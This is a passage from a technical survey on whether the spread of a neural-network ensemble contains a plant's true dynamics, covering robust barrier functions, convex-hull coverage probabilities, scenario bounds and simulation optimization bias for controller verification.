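The box is also much wider than the hull. For the five pole angles from 0.10 to 0.14 radians, it runs from about 0.078 to 0.162, about twice the members' range. It widens further when one member disagrees with the rest. With the learned coefficients from the earlier veto example (1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 2.3), the box reaches 2.75, so the controller must handle a plant considerably worse than the outlying member.

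Wang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 108 degrees of upright for 0.7 seconds. They trained the ensemble on 300 samples and compared the resulting safe sets with the true one, computed from the real equations. The set from their method lay entirely inside the true set, but the set computed from the mean prediction alone included states from which the pendulum would fail.

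They also tried bounds from conformal prediction, a method that sets an error band by measuring the model's errors on held-out samples, here 5,000 of them with 95% coverage. The resulting safe set was empty. They attribute this to the band having the same width at every state, so that the largest errors anywhere determine it everywhere. The comparison favours the ensemble on usefulness, but the conformal band comes with a coverage guarantee and the three-deviation box does not. (Coverage of 95% on average still falls short of the lemma, which needs every state.)

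Another baseline replaced the input-dependent error $d_2 u$ with its largest possible size. If the effect of the motor is uncertain by 0.2 per unit of input and the input can reach 5, this baseline allows an error of up to 1 at all times, even when the motor is off, whereas the full game allows no motor error at zero input. The baseline's safe set was smaller than the full game's for every amount of training data tested.

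The hardware test used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, which carried a load at constant speed and had to stay within a rectangle. The ensemble was trained on 120 recorded drives of about five seconds each. With a controller derived from the ensemble's mean prediction, the robot left the rectangle from both starting states tested, although both were in that controller's computed safe set. The robust controller kept the robot inside from two nearby starting states. A second test compared the learned model with a standard textbook model of a steered vehicle. The safety controller based on the textbook model intervened too late and the robot drove out, while the controller based on the ensemble kept it inside. These few drives show that the mean model's safe set was too large, but the two controllers in the first comparison did not start from the same states.

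The authors caution that their method does not scale well to systems with many state variables and that the ensemble's deviations may not accurately reflect the real errors. The second caveat restates the lemma's condition. Whether a spread of this kind contains the true dynamics is a separate question.

### Robust barriers from 2025 and 2026

A less demanding alternative to playing the full game is to sample from it. Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn a barrier function along with an ensemble, and their controller plans 25 or 40 steps ahead. It simulates each plan with a number of imagined runs, called particles, and each particle draws a random member at every step. A plan fails if any particle breaks the condition

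$$h(\mu_e(x,u)) - \kappa\, h(x) - L_h \sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_e(x,u)} \;\ge\; 0$$

for the member $e$ it has drawn. Here $\mu_e$ and $\Sigma_e$ are that member's mean and covariance, and $L_h$ limits how fast $h$ can change. The last term allows for noise, since the expected value of $h$ cannot be lower than its value at the mean by more than $L_h$ times the size of the noise.

The check covers a random sample of the switching set, so it can miss a bad sequence of members. Suppose one member in five predicts a violation at some step and the planner uses 20 particles. If all the particles are in nearly the same state, the chance that none draws that member is $0.8^{20}$, or about 1.2%. More particles reduce this chance but do not eliminate it. Training, by contrast, uses all the members and applies a penalty whenever any one of them breaks the condition at a visited state.

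Kaypak and colleagues evaluated five trained controllers on each of six simulated driving tasks, with 200 runs per controller, and none of the 6,000 runs was unsafe. The barrier accounts for only part of this result. A baseline that planned with an ensemble and a learned classifier of unsafe states, but had no barrier, was also fully safe on five of the six tasks and safe in 89.5% of runs on the sixth. The barrier made more difference to task completion. In one goal-reaching task, the car reached the goal in 98% of runs with the barrier, against 77% for the baseline.

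They also calculated an upper bound on the probability of leaving the safe set. Over 25 steps (half a second), the bound stayed close to zero throughout the plotted run. Over 40 and 50 steps, it rose whenever the car came close to a wall. They calculated these bounds using the true noise distribution, which an engineer wouldn't have in practice. In another result, the barrier condition carries over from the learned model to the true plant if the left side of the inequality exceeds $L_h$ times the model's combined error in mean and noise size. As with the lemma of Wang and colleagues, someone has to supply that error.

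In *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics*, Lefringhausen, Aziz Hanna and colleagues (2025) sample candidate plants from a probability distribution instead of training separate networks. They assume that the plant's equations are polynomials with unknown coefficients, and draw many sets of coefficients that fit the recorded data. They then search for one barrier that works for all the models in a training group and test it on models they held back. Their problem doesn't strictly need a shared barrier, because the true plant has one fixed set of coefficients, but a shared barrier also covers switching among all the models for which it holds.

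All of these methods scale poorly with the number of state variables. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) avoids solving the game exactly by training both a controller and an opponent that chooses disturbances within fixed limits. On a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables, all 50 test runs against the trained opponent stayed safe with the paper's filter, compared with 38% with a filter that switches abruptly to a backup controller and 16% with no filter. The disturbance limits are prescribed, not derived from an ensemble, but an engineer could let the opponent choose an ensemble member, or a set of weights over the members, at each step.

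*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) takes a step in that direction by setting the game inside a learned model, where the opponent shifts the model's predictions within limits calibrated from data. In both cases the opponent is a trained network that may not have found the worst disturbance, so a controller that withstands it has passed a demanding test but has not been proven robust.

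## Whether the spread of an ensemble contains the true dynamics

A proof against the hull or the box carries over to the true plant if the plant's next state lies inside that set at every state the closed loop visits. The verifier can't check this, because it works only with the members. The evidence has to come from how engineers train ensembles and from measurements of the members' prediction errors.

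### What a credible set requires

In Bayesian statistics, the engineer starts with a prior, a probability distribution over candidate plants that she chooses before seeing any data. The recorded data $D$ turn the prior into a posterior, which favours the plants most likely to have produced those recordings. A set $\Theta$ of plants is a 95% credible set if the posterior probability that it contains the true plant $f^*$ is at least 95%:

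$$P(f^* \in \Theta \mid D) \ge 0.95.$$

A controller that is safe on every plant in $\Theta$ is then safe on the true plant with probability at least 95%, if the prior was reasonable. The 95% applies to the plant as a whole, so it covers every state and every step of a run at once.

Suppose the only unknown in the cart-pole is the friction between cart and track, and its posterior is normal with mean 0.0005 and standard deviation 0.00005. About 95% of the posterior probability lies between friction values of 0.0004 and 0.0006. The hull of the two plants with those values covers the plants between them almost exactly, as in the earlier friction example. Two members are enough here because the posterior is known and the members were chosen to bracket most of it.

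Training does not place the ensemble's members so that they contain the true dynamics with a known probability. Five trained networks are five points in a space of functions, and a posterior that spreads its probability smoothly gives any five points a probability of zero, so the fixed-member set can't be a credible set under such a posterior. The hull and the box are far larger, because the true plant may match a different blend of members at every state, but training does not give a probability for them either.

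### Errors that the members share

Split the error of member $i$ at a state $x$ and input $u$ into two parts:

$$f_i(x,u) - f^*(x,u) = b(x,u) + d_i(x,u).$$

Here $b$ is the error that would remain after averaging the predictions of infinitely many members, and $d_i$ is member $i$'s deviation from that average. The shared error $b$ cancels when we subtract one member's prediction from another's, so the spread depends only on the $d_i$. Five members whose predictions are all about 0.05 radians too high can still agree to within 0.001 radians.

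Shared errors can come from the data. If a speed sensor reads 3% low, every member learns a plant that is 3% too slow, and resampling does not help because each resample contains the same faulty readings. Shared errors can also come from the training loss. Suppose a robot pushes a block that sometimes sticks and sometimes slides 2 cm from what looks like the same state. If the members minimize squared error, they all learn the average, a slide of about 1 cm that never happens.

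The architecture matters most where there are no data. Suppose a plant's drag equals the square of its speed, in suitable units, and the recordings cover only speeds from 0 to 2. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so beyond the last recording it typically continues in a straight line. If the five members all predict a drag of 4 at speed 2 and continue with slopes of 3.6, 3.7, 3.8, 3.9 and 4.0, then at speed 5 they predict drags between 14.8 and 16.0, but the true drag is 25. The members disagree a little more there than near the data, but their spread of 1.2 does not reveal that every prediction is too low by at least 9.

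Random starting weights may make the members extrapolate differently, but no term in the training loss encourages this variation. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025) lists ensembles among the models whose uncertainty does not reliably grow with distance from the training data. One mechanism that can keep it small is feature collapse, in which a network's inner layers map distant inputs to nearly the same internal values. If every member treats an unfamiliar state like a familiar one, they can all predict the same dynamics they learned for the familiar state.

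### How often five predictions surround the truth

Even without shared errors, a small ensemble can fail to enclose the true next state because the convex hull of $M$ predictions has at most $M-1$ dimensions. In a state space with five or more dimensions, the hull of five predictions therefore has no volume, and the true next state will almost never lie in it.

In lower dimensions, a theorem that James Wendel proved in the early 1960s gives the exact probability. Kabluchko and Tarasov (2026), in *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls*, state its two conditions. Flipping the sign of any member's error must leave the joint distribution of the errors unchanged, and no $n$ of the errors may be linearly dependent, except with probability zero. For $M$ members and $n$ state variables, with $M > n$,

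$$P(\text{truth in hull}) = \frac{1}{2^{M-1}}\sum_{j=n}^{M-1}\binom{M-1}{j}.$$

This is also the probability of getting at least $n$ heads in $M-1$ tosses of a fair coin. *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) uses this interpretation. For five members and one state variable, it is the probability of at least one head in four tosses, so the hull contains the truth with probability 15/16, or about 94%.

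The case of two variables shows where the formula comes from. Suppose each member's error is drawn as an arrow from the true next state. The hull excludes that state exactly when some direction $v$ makes an acute angle with all five arrows. Since each arrow could equally well point the opposite way, there are $2^5 = 32$ equally likely sign patterns. For a given $v$, exactly one pattern puts all five arrows at acute angles to $v$. As $v$ turns through a full circle, that pattern changes each time $v$ becomes perpendicular to an arrow, which happens twice per arrow, or ten times in all. The hull therefore excludes the true next state in 10 of the 32 patterns and contains it in the other 22, or 69%.

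The box contains the true dynamics more often than the hull does, because it needs only one member above the true value and one below it in each coordinate. If the coordinates' errors are independent, the box of a five-member ensemble covers all $n$ coordinates with probability $0.9375^n$. The table compares the hull and the box for ensembles of five and ten.

| State variables | Hull, 5 members | Box, 5 members | Hull, 10 members | Box, 10 members |
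|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 69% | 88% | 98% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 31% | 82% | 91% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 6% | 77% | 75% | 99.2% |
| 6 | 0% | 68% | 25% | 98.8% |
| 12 | 0% | 46% | 0% | 97.7% |

An ensemble needs twice as many members as the plant has state variables for its convex hull to have a 50% chance of containing the true dynamics. A drone with 12 state variables therefore needs an ensemble of 24 for a 50% chance and 34 for a 95% chance.

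The dimension that matters is the number of independent directions in which the members can be wrong. If a cart-pole model has built in that velocity is the rate of change of position, it can be wrong mainly in its two accelerations, so the row for two variables fits it better than the row for four. A drone with 12 state variables still has six accelerations to learn, three linear and three angular, which is too many dimensions for the hull of five members to contain the true dynamics. The box figures assume that errors in different coordinates are independent. In reality the same forces act on several coordinates, and the 46% for 12 variables could be anywhere from 25% to 94%, depending on how the errors are related.

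#### Why these figures are favourable

Wendel's first condition allows the members' errors to be large at the same states, but it rules out a shared direction. Suppose that in one dimension each member's own deviation follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that all members share an error $b$. The five predictions then surround the truth with these probabilities:

| Shared error $b$ | 0 | 0.5σ | σ | 2σ |
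|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five predictions surround the truth | 94% | 84% | 58% | 11% |

Adding members makes the ensemble's spread more likely to contain the true dynamics, but the probability rises slowly when the shared error is large. With twenty members, it is still 37% at $b = 2\sigma$.

Error that the members share cannot raise the probability that their hull contains the truth above Wendel's value. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (2021) reports that Wagner and Welzl proved in 2001 that this value is an upper bound for independent draws from any continuous distribution. According to *The minimum neighborliness of a random polytope* (2023), the bound holds with equality only if the distribution is balanced about the point in question. The bound applies to ensembles because, once the data are fixed, members with independent random seeds are independent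 draws from whatever distribution of networks the training produces. So, at a state that the engineer chooses in advance, the hull of five predictions that vary in four dimensions contains the truth at most about 6% of the time, whatever the plant. The argument does not cover members that an engineer trains jointly to disagree or selects after training.

These figures are for a single state, but a proof requires the ensemble to contain the true dynamics along the whole run. If a one-dimensional loop ran for 50 steps and the errors at different steps were independent, five members would contain the true dynamics at every step only 4% of the time. Real errors vary smoothly from one state to the next, so the actual chance should lie between 4% and the single-step 94%.

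### Trained networks as samples from a posterior

The case for trusting the spread starts from the idea that training with random seeds roughly samples from a Bayesian posterior. For a neural network, the posterior is a distribution over its weights $w$, and the Bayesian prediction averages over all of them:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

The integral runs over thousands or millions of weights and nobody can compute it exactly, so an ensemble replaces it with an average over $M$ trained networks. Shahid and colleagues accept this interpretation for their cart-pole models and treat the members as posterior samples that stay the same over the whole prediction. They add that an ensemble finds several separate solutions that fit the data but does not capture the uncertainty around each one. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) finds the same weakness in a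 small example, where the ensemble's mean and standard deviation clearly differed from those of a careful sampling method, although it did better than a simple Bayesian approximation.

#### Very wide networks

For infinitely wide networks, the question has an exact answer. As the layers of a network grow wider, each weight moves less during training, and the network behaves as if it were linear in its weights. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, use this to write down the trained network in closed form:

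$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(Y - f_0(X)\big).$$

Here $f_0$ is the random function that the network computes before training, and $X$ and $Y$ are the recorded inputs and outcomes. The neural tangent kernel $\Theta(x,x')$ measures how far a correction at $x'$ moves the prediction at $x$. Training keeps $f_0$ and adds the correction needed to match every recorded outcome.

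With a single recording $y$ at $x_1$, the formula becomes

$$f_\infty(x) = r\,y + \big(f_0(x) - r f_0(x_1)\big), \qquad r = \Theta(x,x_1)/\Theta(x_1,x_1).$$

The outcome $y$ appears only in the first term, which is the same for every member. With $r = 0.5$, if the plant had responded with 3 instead of 1, every prediction at $x$ would be higher by 1 and the spread would not change. With many recordings, too, the spread in this limit depends on where the engineer collected data and not on what the plant did there. The ensemble therefore has the same spread for a plant that moves smoothly between two recorded states as for one that hits a wall between them.

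A Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that puts a probability distribution directly on functions, has an update formula of the same form, but with the covariance of the random initial functions in place of $\Theta$. In ordinary training the two differ, because $\Theta$ includes contributions from the earlier layers that the covariance of $f_0$ lacks. He and colleagues conclude that a standard ensemble trained with squared error is not a sample from such a posterior, even at infinite width. They add to each member a random function that stays fixed during training and supplies the missing variance. Members trained this way are exact posterior samples in the infinite-width limit, and He and colleagues prove that the resulting predictions are more conservative than those of a standard ensemble, whose spread is too narrow relative to this posterior.

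An older method, which Osband and colleagues developed for reinforcement learning, pulls each member towards its own random prior function during training. If the recordings are noisy, it also adds fresh noise to each member's copy of them. As He and colleagues explain, this gives exact posterior samples for models that are linear in their weights. Ordinary networks are not linear in their weights, so their samples are only approximate.

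#### Comparison with a near-exact posterior

Comparing an ensemble with a real network's posterior requires computing that posterior by brute force. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) did this for networks that classified images and film reviews. It used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that converges to the true posterior if it runs long enough. The computation used 512 specialised chips, and a single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data.

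Deep ensembles gave noticeably different predictions from the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples, but they came closer than standard variational inference, a common Bayesian approximation that needs less compute. Izmailov and colleagues therefore argue that ensembles approximate Bayesian averaging better than some methods that are called Bayesian. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) came closer to the posterior in several settings by adding random regularization to the ensemble members.

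A closer approximation to the posterior does not guarantee better coverage of the true dynamics. Izmailov and colleagues also found that their near-exact Bayesian networks generalized surprisingly poorly when the test data differed from the training data, as happens when a new controller steers a plant into states the recordings barely cover. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025), ordinary ensembles matched or beat ensembles of Bayesian networks once the ensembles were large enough, but only on test data like the training data.

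Now suppose that the five members were exact posterior samples and the prior was right. The true plant would then be statistically like a sixth sample. At any given state, the true value of a single coordinate would be equally likely to have any rank among the six values, so it would lie within the range of the five predictions with probability 4/6, or two thirds. With $M$ members the probability is $(M-1)/(M+1)$, which reaches 95% at 39 members. The five-member probability is lower than Wendel's 94% because Wendel's condition puts the truth at the centre of the members' distribution, whereas a posterior allows the true plant to be in the tail.

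### Credal sets

A credal set is a set of probability distributions, while a credible set is a set of plants to which a single distribution assigns a stated probability.

An ensemble gives a credal set directly if its members predict distributions. Let $p_i(A)$ be the probability that member $i$ assigns to an event $A$ at the next step. The credal set contains every mixture of the members' distributions, and the probability of $A$ under any mixture lies between the members' lowest and highest values:

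$$\min_i p_i(A) \;\le\; \sum_i \lambda_i\, p_i(A) \;\le\; \max_i p_i(A).$$

The five members from the first section predicted pole angles of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.14 radians, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. The last member gives a 15.9% probability that the angle exceeds 0.15, and the first gives less than one in a million. An equal mixture of the five gives 3.7%. The credal set includes the whole interval between the lowest and highest probabilities, so a cautious engineer can plan for 15.9%.

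These bounds also extend to many steps. If every member gives at most a 0.1% probability of leaving a safe set in one step from any state inside it, so does every mixture of the members. The probability of leaving within 50 steps is then at most 5%, even if the mixture weights change at each step. This bound assumes that the plant's true distribution is always one of these mixtures, and the ensemble does not provide a probability that this is true.

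Mixing distributions is different from blending predictions. An equal mixture of two noise-free members sends the state to one prediction or the other at random, never to the point between them. With the two bump-shaped members from earlier, every mixture keeps the state at 1 or −1 and is safe with certainty, while the average plant leaves the safe set. A proof over the credal set of those members would cover random switching but miss the unsafe behavior that appears under the hull.

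An engineer who doesn't trust any one prior can combine credal and credible sets. Suppose one prior leads to a 95% credible interval of 0.0004 to 0.0006 for the cart's friction, and another leads to 0.00045 to 0.00065. The interval from 0.0004 to 0.00065 then has at least 95% probability under both posteriors and any mixture of them. This calculation doesn't apply to a trained ensemble, because its members differ in their random seeds, not their priors.

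### Measured spread and measured error

*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed comparison of spread with actual error for dynamics models. In offline reinforcement learning, a controller learns entirely from recorded data. Model-based methods of this kind usually penalize the controller for entering states where the ensemble disagrees, so it matters whether disagreement tracks error. Lu, Ball and colleagues used two simulated robots, the half-cheetah and a one-legged hopper, and measured error as the squared distance between the predicted and true next states.

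In the first test, they trained an ensemble on one dataset and tested it on others that different controllers had collected on the same robot. The second test was harsher because it used states and inputs that a controller reaches by exploiting the model's mistakes. They trained controllers inside the learned model without any penalty, picked the five whose performance the model overestimated most, and replayed the states and inputs from these controllers' imagined runs in the real simulator to obtain the true next states.

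The table gives rank correlations with the true error. A rank correlation is 1 if the measure orders the states exactly as the error does, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Measure | Half-cheetah, other data | Hopper, other data | Half-cheetah, replayed runs | Hopper, replayed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the pooled prediction | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Largest gap between two members' means | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
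| Largest noise that any member predicts | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The standard deviation, which combines the members' spread with their predicted noise, tracked the error best. Its correlation with the error dropped to 0.61 on the half-cheetah's replayed runs, and Lu and colleagues call for better measures of the errors there. The largest predicted noise did nearly as well, although it ignores disagreement between members. Since the simulator has no noise, the noise the members learned to predict evidently reflected their own inaccuracy. A verifier that uses only the members' mean predictions, as most of the methods in the earlier sections do, discards that information.

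A high rank correlation between spread and error does not imply coverage. Suppose the spread at three states is 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 and the errors are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The rank correlation is perfect, but every error is ten times the spread. This is harmless for a reinforcement-learning penalty, because the designer can scale the penalty up, but a proof would not cover the true dynamics unless the engineer knew the factor of ten and widened the box accordingly. The linear correlations between standard deviation and error were only 0.52 to 0.64, so even a well-chosen scaling factor would leave most of the variation in error unexplained.

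Lu and colleagues also tested how well the spread detects sudden jumps in the error. They compared the worst 1% of steps with ordinary steps in pairs, and the standard deviation was higher at the bad step in 93% of them. That is a good result for a warning signal, but a proof requires the set to contain the true next state at every step. Errors tended to come in spikes rather than simply building up along a run, and the model could return to realistic states after a spike. A check of only the final state could therefore miss a period when the prediction was badly wrong.

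The standard deviation was worse at detecting distance from the data than at detecting error. It picked out the steps furthest from the recordings in 90% of comparisons at the 1% level, but in only 79% at the 10% level. This is partly because a model can be accurate far from its data, in which case a small spread is correct. Lu and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from larger ensembles, as the best size depended on the robot, the data and the measure.

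#### One step and many steps on the cart-pole

Shahid and colleagues tested their cart-pole ensemble on a run with a new starting state and a new force pattern, $-4\cos(4.5t)$ instead of the $5\sin(6t)$ used in training. They judged the bands by eye and reported no coverage figures. In one-step predictions, the members disagreed too little to test whether their spread contained the true dynamics. Over many steps, the bands widened as the predictions got worse, as they should, but eventually became too wide to be useful. The very wide band at step 800 probably contains the true state, but that is weak evidence that the narrow band at step 20 does.

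They also point out that an ensemble's variance tends to rise where its predictions are inaccurate, but not necessarily when the data come from a changed system, which is a problem for fault detection. For example, suppose the cart's bearing wears out after training and its friction doubles. The states and inputs look the same as before, so the members still agree, and they all predict the motion of a cart with the original friction.

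#### A recent coverage figure

Ataei and colleagues measured coverage directly, though for a one-dimensional curve and not a plant. They trained ten spline networks, which build their output from smooth polynomial pieces, on 50 samples of $10\cos(x)$ between $-2\pi$ and $2\pi$, and set the band at three standard deviations. Over ten repetitions, the true curve lay outside the band at 4.3% of test points on average, with a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points. If the errors had followed a normal distribution with the ensemble's mean and standard deviation, the figure would have been 0.27%. Giving the splines extra support points at the ends of the range reduced the average to 0.36%, so coverage depended heavily on the architecture. The test points came from the same range as the training data, which is the easy case. With ten members, a three-deviation band always contains every prediction,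 so the members' own range would have missed the curve at least as often.

An engineer can make the same count for her own plant by checking how many held-out recordings fall inside the box. If 962 of 1,000 do, the box covers 96.2% of such transitions, and a 50-step run through similar states would leave it about 1.9 times on average. The count holds only for states like those in the recordings. (Conformal calibration, which comes up again later, turns such counts into a formal guarantee.)

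### Searching for inputs where members err together

A held-out test checks only the recorded points, and ensemble members may fail together between those points. Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022), in *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, used a neural network verifier to search for such joint failures in ensembles of image classifiers. They started from images that all the networks classified correctly. For each pair of networks, they combined the two into one larger network with a shared input, then used the verifier to check whether any change to the image within a small fixed limit would make both wrong.

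They ran 108,000 such queries on images of handwritten digits and of clothing, with six limits on the size of the change. The verifier found a joint error in 49,978 of them. The best of three methods that search by following gradients found only 27,703, so ordinary testing would have missed almost half of the joint errors that the verifier found. (The two networks did not have to make the same mistake. In one example, one network read a 9 as a 2 and the other read it as a 7, which would at least show up as disagreement.)

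The ten digit networks had similar accuracy on ordinary test images, between 96.29% and 96.57%, yet some failed jointly with their partners much more often than others. When Amir and colleagues replaced a network prone to joint errors with one less prone to them, the ensemble became significantly more robust to small changes to the image, while its ordinary accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. They checked pairs of networks because larger queries were too slow. About 1% of the pairwise queries on digits timed out, compared with 35% of the queries on all five networks, which had a limit of 24 hours per query.

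This works for images because a slightly altered 9 is still a 9, so the right answer is known nearby. For a plant, the engineer needs a similar assumption, such as a limit on how fast the next state can change with the current one. Suppose a recording shows that the state 1.0 leads to 0.8, and she knows that the next state changes by at most 2 for each unit of change in the state. From any state within 0.05 of 1.0, the true next state must then lie between 0.7 and 0.9. She can use the verifier to check whether all five members predict more than 0.9, or all less than 0.7, somewhere in that range. If so, the hull and the box both exclude the true plant at that state, and she has found a shared error without running the plant again. If the verifier proves that no such state exists, the members may still all be wrong in the same direction by a smaller amount. The method does not help at states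 far from every recording.

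## What a finite number of verified models says about an unseen one

A controller that passes verification against every member of an ensemble might still fail against another network trained on the same data with a new random seed. Elementary probability gives an upper bound on how likely this is, but the bound is weak for an ensemble of the usual size.

### Counting passes

Let $p$ be the probability that the controller fails against a newly trained member. Because members with independent seeds are independent draws, all $N$ pass with probability $(1-p)^N$. If $p$ were larger than $1-\beta^{1/N}$, a clean sweep would have a probability below $\beta$. An engineer who sees $N$ passes can therefore conclude, with confidence $1-\beta$, that

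$$p \le 1 - \beta^{1/N}.$$

The table gives this limit at 95% confidence ($\beta = 0.05$).

| Members, all passing | Chance that the next one fails is at most |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The 45% is the highest failure rate that five passes can't rule out, and the actual rate may be much lower. An engineer who initially considers every value of $p$ equally plausible would put the chance of failure on the sixth member at $1/(N+2)$, or one in seven, which is still a high risk for a drone.

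An undecided check counts as a failure here. With one failure, the engineer needs 93 members instead of 59 to get the limit down to 5%. If 59 out of 60 members pass, the limit is 7.7%.

### The scenario approach

Engineers often use the members to choose something, such as the width of a safety margin, and then want to know whether the choice will hold for a new member. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, studied this kind of problem in general. The engineer wants the cheapest choice $z$ that respects a constraint for every possible plant $\omega$:

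$$\min_z \; a^\top z \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell(z,\omega) \le 0 \;\text{ for all } \omega .$$

There are usually infinitely many plants, so the scenario approach draws $N$ of them at random and enforces the constraint only for those. Let $V$ be the probability that the resulting choice violates the constraint for a new draw. If the problem is convex in $z$, and $z$ consists of $d$ numbers, then

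$$P(V > v) \;\le\; \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N}{i} v^i (1-v)^{N-i}.$$

The outer probability is over the $N$ draws. *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (Campi and Garatti) proves that the bound is exact for "fully supported" problems, in which $d$ of the draws always determine the solution. The bound requires the draws to be independent, but they can come from any distribution.

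With $d = 1$ the sum has a single term, $(1-v)^N$, which is the same as the pass-counting bound. One use is a tube around a reference model that the engineer trained separately. She finds the smallest half-width $r$ for which all 59 members stay within $r$ of the reference at every state in the region. Since $r$ is the only number she chose, she can be 95% confident that the next member has at most a 5% chance of leaving the tube anywhere in the region. If she then verifies the controller against every plant in the tube, the proof also covers switching and blending among the members inside it.

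The more numbers the designer chooses using the ensemble, the more members she needs. To keep the 5% limit at 95% confidence, she needs 93 members if she chooses two numbers and 311 if she chooses ten. If she chooses $d$ numbers using $N$ members, the chance of a violation, averaged over the draws, is at most $d/(N+1)$. The interval between the lowest and highest of five predictions of one coordinate has $d = 2$, so the average chance that a sixth prediction falls outside it is 2/6. This matches the two-thirds coverage of exact posterior samples in the previous section.

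Training a neural controller on the members is also a choice, with each weight a decision variable. With 1,000 weights, bringing $d/(N+1)$ down to 5% would take about 20,000 members, and the bound assumes a convex problem, which training is not. Later versions of the theory replace $d$ with the solution's "complexity", roughly the number of draws that affected it. *Compression, Generalization and Learning* (2023) traces this development and links complexity to how far a dataset can be compressed without changing what the algorithm learns from it. The engineer can compute complexity only after solving the problem, so she does not know in advance how many members she will need.

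### The next draw and the true plant

All of these bounds concern another draw from the same source. *Scen-Opt* (2026), a software toolbox for scenario optimization, bounds the risk for a newly observed instance. Sometimes the true plant is such an instance. If an engineer measures 59 drones from a factory and verifies one controller against an accurate model of each, the next drone off the line is a sixtieth draw, and the 5% limit applies to that real machine. The bound also applies to the true plant if the models are samples from a Bayesian posterior with a correct prior, like the sampled polynomial plants of Lefringhausen and colleagues.

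A deep ensemble fits neither case, because training with another seed produces another network, not the physical system. In the earlier drag example, every member predicted a drag of 16 or less where the true drag was 25, so a controller that copes with any drag up to 20 would pass against 59 or 59,000 such members.

### Members that have already trained the controller

The pass-counting argument also holds only if the controller is independent of the members used to test it. Suppose an engineer has 1,000 candidate controllers, each of which fails against half of all possible members. Against any five members, about 31 of the candidates will pass every check by luck. If she picks one of those 31, the formula gives a failure rate of at most 45%, but the true rate is still 50%. Training against the members creates the same problem on a larger scale, because it searches an enormous number of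 controllers for one that does well on them.

Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, saw the effect in simulated robots. They alternated between fitting dynamics networks to recorded motion and improving a controller inside those networks. When they used a single network on a swimming robot, the controller's predicted performance rose by the end of each round of training while its real performance fell. They explain that training steers the controller towards states where data are scarce and the model errs in the controller's favour. Testing the controller from fresh starting states didn't solve the problem, because the test used the same network, with the same errors.

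Kurutach and colleagues trained a controller on a deep ensemble, drawing a random member at every simulated step. Performance kept improving as they increased the ensemble from one network to 5, 10 and 20, and the method matched the best model-free algorithms with about a hundredth of the data. When they trained on the members' mean or median prediction instead, the controller still overfitted, and its performance on the half-cheetah declined late in training. Using the same member for each whole simulated run also left room for the controller to overfit to particular members.

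They also used the ensemble to decide when to stop. After every five updates they checked whether more than 70% of the members predicted an improvement, and stopped soon after the share fell below that. This is a sensible stopping rule, but it can't test the finished controller because it relies on the members that trained it. Verifying the controller against those members has the same problem, because although each proof is valid for its member, training has already selected a controller that suits that member.

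#### The size of the bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect simulation optimization bias. Write $J(\theta, f)$ for the score of controller $\theta$ on plant $f$, and let $f_1,\dots,f_n$ be the sampled plants. The bias is

$$b_n = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\theta \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n J(\theta, f_i)\Big] - \max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta, f)\big] \;\ge\; 0 .$$

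The inequality holds because the best score on the sampled plants is at least the score that the truly best controller gets on them, which on average equals that controller's true score. The best training score is therefore, on average, at least as high as the true score of even the best possible controller. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same inequality for data-driven decisions in general, under the name "optimizer's curse".

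The bias can't grow as $n$ increases, but it can be slow to vanish. In an example from Muratore and colleagues, a person will be shot vertically from a catapult on either Mars or Venus, without knowing which, and wants to set the spring to minimize the expected height. With 30 sampled planets, the predicted height was on average about 0.9 m lower than the best possible setting could achieve.

#### Held-out members

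The remedy is to test on plants that were not used in training. Muratore and colleagues do this within their training method. They train a candidate controller on one set of simulated plants, then draw fresh plants and train several reference controllers on those. The gap between the candidate's score and the references' scores on the fresh plants indicates how much performance the candidate loses on plants it has not seen. If an upper confidence limit on that loss is too high, they start again with more plants. In simulation, the resulting controllers kept their performance over a wider range of ball masses, friction values and delays than controllers trained on a single model. They also transferred to a real ball-balancing plate and a real cart-pole without further training. The method takes a lot of computation. With 20 reference controllers, each trained on as many plants as the candidate,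 less than 5% of the simulated data would go into training the controller that the engineer uses.

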